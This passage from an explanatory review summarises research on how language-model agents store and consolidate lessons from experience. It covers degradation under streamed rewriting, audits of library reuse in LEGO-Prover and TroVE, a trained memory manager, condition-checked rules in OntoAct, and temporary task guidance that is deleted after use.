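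Streaming produced the worst lessons. In ALFWorld, agents with streamed lessons scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than agents with one-pass lessons, although both sets of lessons came from the same records. Grouped lessons were better than lessons from a mixed pool. When lessons were streamed, batches that mixed task types hurt performance more than batches of a single type.

The streamed lessons usually helped at first. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100, sometimes falling below the score of an agent with no memory. In WebShop, Zhang and colleagues used Agent Workflow Memory, a method that writes reusable procedures. Agents succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same rate as without memory.

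Starting with good lessons didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote a set of grouped lessons for ALFWorld, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then kept updating them from the same records. The lessons became less useful to all three models tested with them. The smaller model may have caused much of this damage, but an owner who switches to a cheaper model would face the same risk.

### Failing puzzles it had already solved

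The clearest test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Zhang and colleagues generated their own puzzles from two independent parts. One part determines which objects change, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and the other determines what happens to them, such as a new colour or a border.

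They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. After ten rounds of streaming, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19. With one-pass lessons, it still solved at least 18. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, the average with streamed lessons was 55.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that GPT-5.4 *failed*, but the results show that it is roughly the share it still solved.)

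The repetitions also weaken the case for one-pass lessons, because accuracy with these lessons averaged 70.0%, down from the original 100%. Both drops may be partly due to the researchers selecting puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved, since it may not solve them every time.

A second set of 33 puzzles allows for this variation. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of them in at least one of ten runs, with an average accuracy of 58.5%. After one round of consolidation, the average was almost unchanged at 55.1%, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons apparently made some puzzles much easier and others practically impossible, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the average. After ten rounds, the average had fallen to 38.5%, and GPT-5.4 never solved 13 puzzles.

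### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow practice

The first of three causes that Zhang and colleagues identify is that the model groups records that don't belong together. When it was free to keep examples, it needed 71 steps and 568 examples before its memory contained all six puzzle families. An agent that had to write lessons from every eight new examples started well before that point, and it often combined puzzles from different families in a single lesson.

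Another cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, one type of task requires putting an object somewhere, and another requires cleaning it first. "Find the object, pick it up and take it to its destination" is a good lesson for the first type, but if rewriting removes the note on which tasks it is for, an agent that needs to clean a mug may skip that step. The more often the model rewrote lessons from one type, the more those lessons interfered with the other type.

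The researchers measured this loss in a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. An agent that kept merging its lessons from all earlier tasks finished 203 points behind one that wrote fresh lessons for each task. The merging agent also accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast and useless ones about twenty times as fast, based on a language model's judgments of the stored lessons. In WebShop, deleting a single faulty procedure raised the success rate. That procedure had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying the product.

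The third cause is a narrow stream of examples. When the researchers repeatedly supplied puzzles from one family, accuracy held up on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. A lesson printed in the paper shows how this can happen. For puzzles with two input grids, the solver is instructed to put the grids side by side and give every shape in the left one the same colour. Putting the grids side by side is what defines the family, but the colouring is a detail of the examples, and another puzzle from the family might require a border round each shape instead.

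To find out which step of an update causes the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do after each puzzle. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

| What GPT-5.4 did after each of 400 puzzles | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Kept nothing | 38.6% |
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
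| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the solved puzzles and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding rewriting gained 7 points, and hiding earlier lessons from the model gained another 20. An early mistake can evidently do harm by influencing later lessons, even if it is never rewritten. But hiding earlier lessons isn't practical, because the model then writes the same lesson many times. With batches of eight puzzles, it stored almost five times as many lessons and eventually ran out of room in its prompt, and hiding the earlier ones no longer helped.

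### Keeping the episodes instead

The solved puzzles in the last row of the table are an example of what Zhang and colleagues call an episodic-only memory. The agent puts its records, possibly shortened, in the prompt without combining them into lessons. The researchers compared this with three methods that write lessons, and the table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Test and model | No memory | All records | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
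|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

Records did better than every kind of lesson in ALFWorld, often by a wide margin. The differences were smaller in AppWorld, where ACE's lessons worked best for Claude Haiku 4.5. ACE also reached 76% with Qwen3.5-27B when it had access to the correct answers. Lessons can therefore do better than the records they came from, but designers need to compare the two directly, because doing better than an agent with no memory is much easier.

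Records keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent can't store and reread everything indefinitely, so it will eventually need some kind of abstraction. They found that lengthening a prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 791,000 with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the failures of consolidation, although the test doesn't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy.

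The researchers also let agents decide whether to keep an example, delete it or turn it into a lesson. These agents mostly kept examples and, according to the abstract, were twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. Their advantage is much less clear in a table of ten repeated runs. With batches of one, agents with a choice scored 49.0% and the others 43.2%, but with batches of 32 they scored 55.4% and the others 59.0%. The results may differ because of what the solver could read. When it saw only the lessons written by an agent with a choice, it did no better than with no memory, and nearly all the benefit came from the stored examples.

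### Newer models that manage their own memory

A more capable model might write better lessons and recognize bad ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran four newer models, each with its maximum reasoning budget, in OpenCode, a general coding agent that let them inspect, revise and delete anything in their memory. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best result | Updates before best result | After 400 updates |
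|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models declined from their best result. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below their starting points, GLM 5.2 returned to its starting point, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points higher than without memory. Measuring from the best of several results exaggerates a decline, because the best result is partly luck and a single puzzle changes the score by two points. But the 22-point falls for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too large to dismiss as luck. GPT-5.5 had little to gain because it already solved most of the puzzles.

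Seven published memory systems also got worse after reaching their best result in at least one test, though some of the declines were close to zero. The researchers then used GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, to try to restore accuracy with a degraded memory. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning. Much of the gain therefore probably came from relying less on the lessons.

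### Do agents use a library item twice?

A lesson or function contributes to transfer only if the agent uses it outside the task that produced it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines whether this happens in two mathematical systems whose designers had reported better accuracy. LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check, and stores small proved results, or lemmas, for later use. TroVE answers mathematical questions by writing Python programs, and stores functions it might reuse.

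LEGO-Prover produced more than 20,000 lemmas. Its published logs cover the final, successful attempt at each problem it solved, and only 1,233 of the lemmas, about 6%, appeared in the prompts for those attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Five more recurred by name but with different text, and none of the six appeared in a third solution.

TroVE's logs were not available, so the researchers ran it again on 3,201 questions. It ended with 15 functions of its own. It reused two of them in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

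If the libraries were hardly used, something else must have raised the accuracy. TroVE generates 15 programs per question, five of which may draw on the library, and takes the most common answer. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced those five with five that couldn't use the library. Accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%, and accuracy fell slightly in only one of the four subjects, geometry. They attribute TroVE's gains to the vote among many attempts. For LEGO-Prover, they suggest the benefit came from retrying failed steps. When they gave each problem its own library, the system solved only one fewer problem, but this test had just 12 problems.

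A lemma might still help if the system adapts it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by calculating what share of a lemma's words would have to be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, within a proof. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover had retrieved for a problem resembled the finished proof more closely than lemmas it hadn't retrieved, so it did adapt some of them. When the researchers looked for lemmas that resembled the proofs of two problems, the difference between retrieved and unretrieved lemmas disappeared, so each lemma the system used was useful for only one problem.

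One attempt by LEGO-Prover costs about six times as much as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly. With the o3-mini model, it costs 14 times as much. The table shows the share of competition problems solved.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
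| GPT-4o, a fifth of the problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

Once the researchers accounted for the extra computation, the library no longer seemed to help the two stronger models. Longer runs gave the same result, so the lack of benefit wasn't just because LEGO-Prover was slow to build a useful library.

These audits cover two systems and models from 2023 to early 2025, and current models may reuse their own code more often. The problems may also have offered few chances to reuse code. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through TroVE's questions and suspected that they were too varied and that standard Python libraries already covered the common steps. A robot that opens hundreds of doors has more opportunity to reuse a lesson than a program that attempts each mathematical problem once.

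### Training a model to write the lessons

Systems that learn how to write lessons have produced better results. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a second, smaller model as a memory manager and leaves the model that performs the tasks unchanged. The manager writes several candidate lessons from each record. They differ in how much detail they keep, and each may be text, a list of properties, a chain of steps or a tree of goals.

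The task model then tries each candidate on other tasks. A candidate scores 0 if the task fails. If it succeeds after $T$ steps, the score is

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{T_{\max} - T}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ and $T_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest numbers of steps. If these are 30 and 10, a lesson that leads to success in 15 steps scores 0.775. Training makes the manager more likely to write lessons like the high-scoring ones. The measure therefore rewards lessons for being useful in action, not for sounding sensible.

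The table compares the trained manager to full records and to ExpeL, which writes general insights and retrieves successful records. The ALFWorld figures are percentages of tasks completed in rooms that were not in training, and the ScienceWorld figures are average scores.

| Test and task model | No memory | Full records | ExpeL | Trained manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 80.6 |
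| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 48.6 |

Liang and colleagues found that written lessons helped more than full records on new tasks, and that full records slightly reduced performance in ScienceWorld. Their method avoids the repeated rewriting that caused problems for Zhang and colleagues, because the manager retrieves relevant records and summarizes them for the current task. For ScienceWorld, they used only lessons from failures, since summaries of successes often made performance worse.

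Training the manager accounts for part of the gain. In one ALFWorld comparison, the full system completed 90.7% of tasks, an otherwise identical system with an untrained manager completed 83.6%, and an agent without memory completed 62.9%. A manager trained on ALFWorld also helped on ScienceWorld, raising the score from 19.2 to 27.4, close to the 29.2 achieved with a manager trained on ScienceWorld itself.

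Evidence about the right amount of detail is weaker. When the researchers applied lessons from ALFWorld to BabyAI, a grid world with different observations and actions, detailed lessons reduced success from 16.7% to 13.5%, while more abstract ones raised it to 17.7%. This fits the idea that coarser knowledge transfers better, but judging by the percentages, the test probably had 96 tasks, so the abstract lessons would have gained only one. Also, a hand-written rule, rather than the manager, sets how abstract the lessons are, giving detailed lessons to similar tasks and abstract ones to dissimilar tasks.

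### Rules that keep their conditions

Free-text lessons easily lose the conditions under which they apply, because nothing forces the model to restate them. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires each rule to name the types of object involved, their roles and the conditions that must hold. A language model proposes the rules from a fixed set of records, and a program accepts only those that fit the required form, cite their sources and pass further checks.

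Suppose a factory's records show that machine B stopped when machine A failed, and that machine C stopped when B failed. The general rule concerns a *supplier* and a *recipient*, so it applies to any pair of connected machines. When C stops again, the agent can inspect B and then A. The program marks each condition of a proposed explanation as true, false or unknown. It treats the explanation as refuted if any condition is false, and as confirmed only if all are true. The program also blocks any action that breaks a known rule and gives the model the reason.

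Lee and colleagues tested the system on simulated factories with hidden faults. The strongest competitor, IfR, stores its rules as ordinary sentences. Both systems used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Factory size | Faults repaired, OntoAct | Faults repaired, IfR | Failed repairs per fault, OntoAct | Failed repairs per fault, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
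| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

The largest difference is in failed repairs, which would matter in a real factory. The researchers designed this test themselves, but OntoAct also did well on existing tests. It completed 132 of 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, while the next best system completed 129.

The effect of checking conditions is clearest in Mars, a survival game with altered rules. Both OntoAct and IfR had correctly learned certain rules about required resources. OntoAct's language model still proposed actions that broke these rules in 70 of 245 cases, and the program stopped all 70. IfR carried out such actions in 20 of 107 cases and had to recover from the failures. A model may therefore not follow a lesson even when the lesson is correct and in its prompt. However, when the game changed in three ways at once, OntoAct did almost as badly as the other agents.

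Conditions can also be too strict. NeSyC, another system that checks actions against symbolic rules, learned such restrictive conditions in Mars that its agent often waited instead of acting. It repaired nothing in the factories. Its rules permitted no action in too many situations, which is another form of low coverage.

People supplied OntoAct's vocabulary of types, relations and properties in advance, and the rules of each world stayed the same during a test. Even if the vocabulary included *alarmed*, OntoAct does not block an action just because a reading is missing. The robot in building B might therefore open a door without checking it for an alarm, unless its designers required the check.

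### Writing guidance for one task and discarding it

If stored lessons get worse over time, an agent could write them only when it needs them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (October 2026) proposed this as Anti-Persistence in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The agent permanently stores a record of each task and whether it succeeded. Before a new task, it retrieves similar records and may have the language model write guidance from them. After the task, it stores the new record and deletes the guidance.

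The aim is to interrupt a cycle that the researchers call error reproduction. A faulty lesson leads to a faulty action, the action enters the record, and the model later derives the same lesson from it. Deleting the original lesson doesn't break the cycle once the action is in the record. The evidence for this cycle is only correlational. Lessons descended from ones associated with failure were more often associated with failure themselves, but difficult tasks could produce the same pattern.

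For each task, the agent chooses among four options. It can use the records as they are, extract patterns of action from successes, write a broader plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. It estimates the value of each option from its results on similar tasks, subtracts a small penalty for the extra call to the language model, and adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried:

$$\text{score} = \hat r + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

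Here $\hat r$ is the estimated value after the penalty, $N$ is the number of similar past tasks it consults, $n$ is how many of them used the option, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

The paper illustrates this with the task of heating an egg and putting it on a table. With $N = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, warnings have an estimated value of 0.65 based on two past tasks, so their score is $0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19$, the highest of the four. The model reads three failures and writes that the agent must hold an object before heating it and heat it before putting it on the table, and that it shouldn't search the cupboards for a microwave that is in plain view. The agent follows these warnings, and the system then deletes them.

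Wang and colleagues tested the method with each of three language models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table shows average success on tasks outside the training set and the average number of model calls per task.

| What the agent keeps | Success | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records and outcomes, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
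| Records and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |

Temporary guidance had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. The reduction in calls is too small to matter much. Stored lessons did worse than stored records in seven combinations but better than no memory in all nine. This is further evidence that written lessons can help on unseen tasks, even if other uses of the same experience help more.

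A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent deleted its guidance or stored it for later tasks. Deleting it was better in all four cases. With Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld, the agent succeeded on 54.7% of tasks when it deleted guidance and 26.7% when it stored it, slightly below the 29.3% of an agent without memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost much less by storing guidance, with success falling from 96.0% to 92.7%.

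Some of the advantage of temporary guidance depends on a setting that controls how quickly the agent discounts old results when it chooses an option. With Qwen3-Coder-Next in WebShop, temporary guidance scored 54.0% at the chosen setting and between 44.7% and 48.7% at the three others. Keeping only records scored 50.7%, so temporary guidance scored higher only at the chosen setting. In ALFWorld, it scored higher than keeping only records at all four settings.

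Discarding the guidance also changes what people can inspect. If the robot in building B worked this way, a guard could read its guidance for one door, but the owners would have no lasting list of lessons to check before sending the robot to another building. They could have it write guidance for sample doors and look for a mention of alarms, but the guidance at a real door might differ because it would depend on which records the robot retrieved at that moment.
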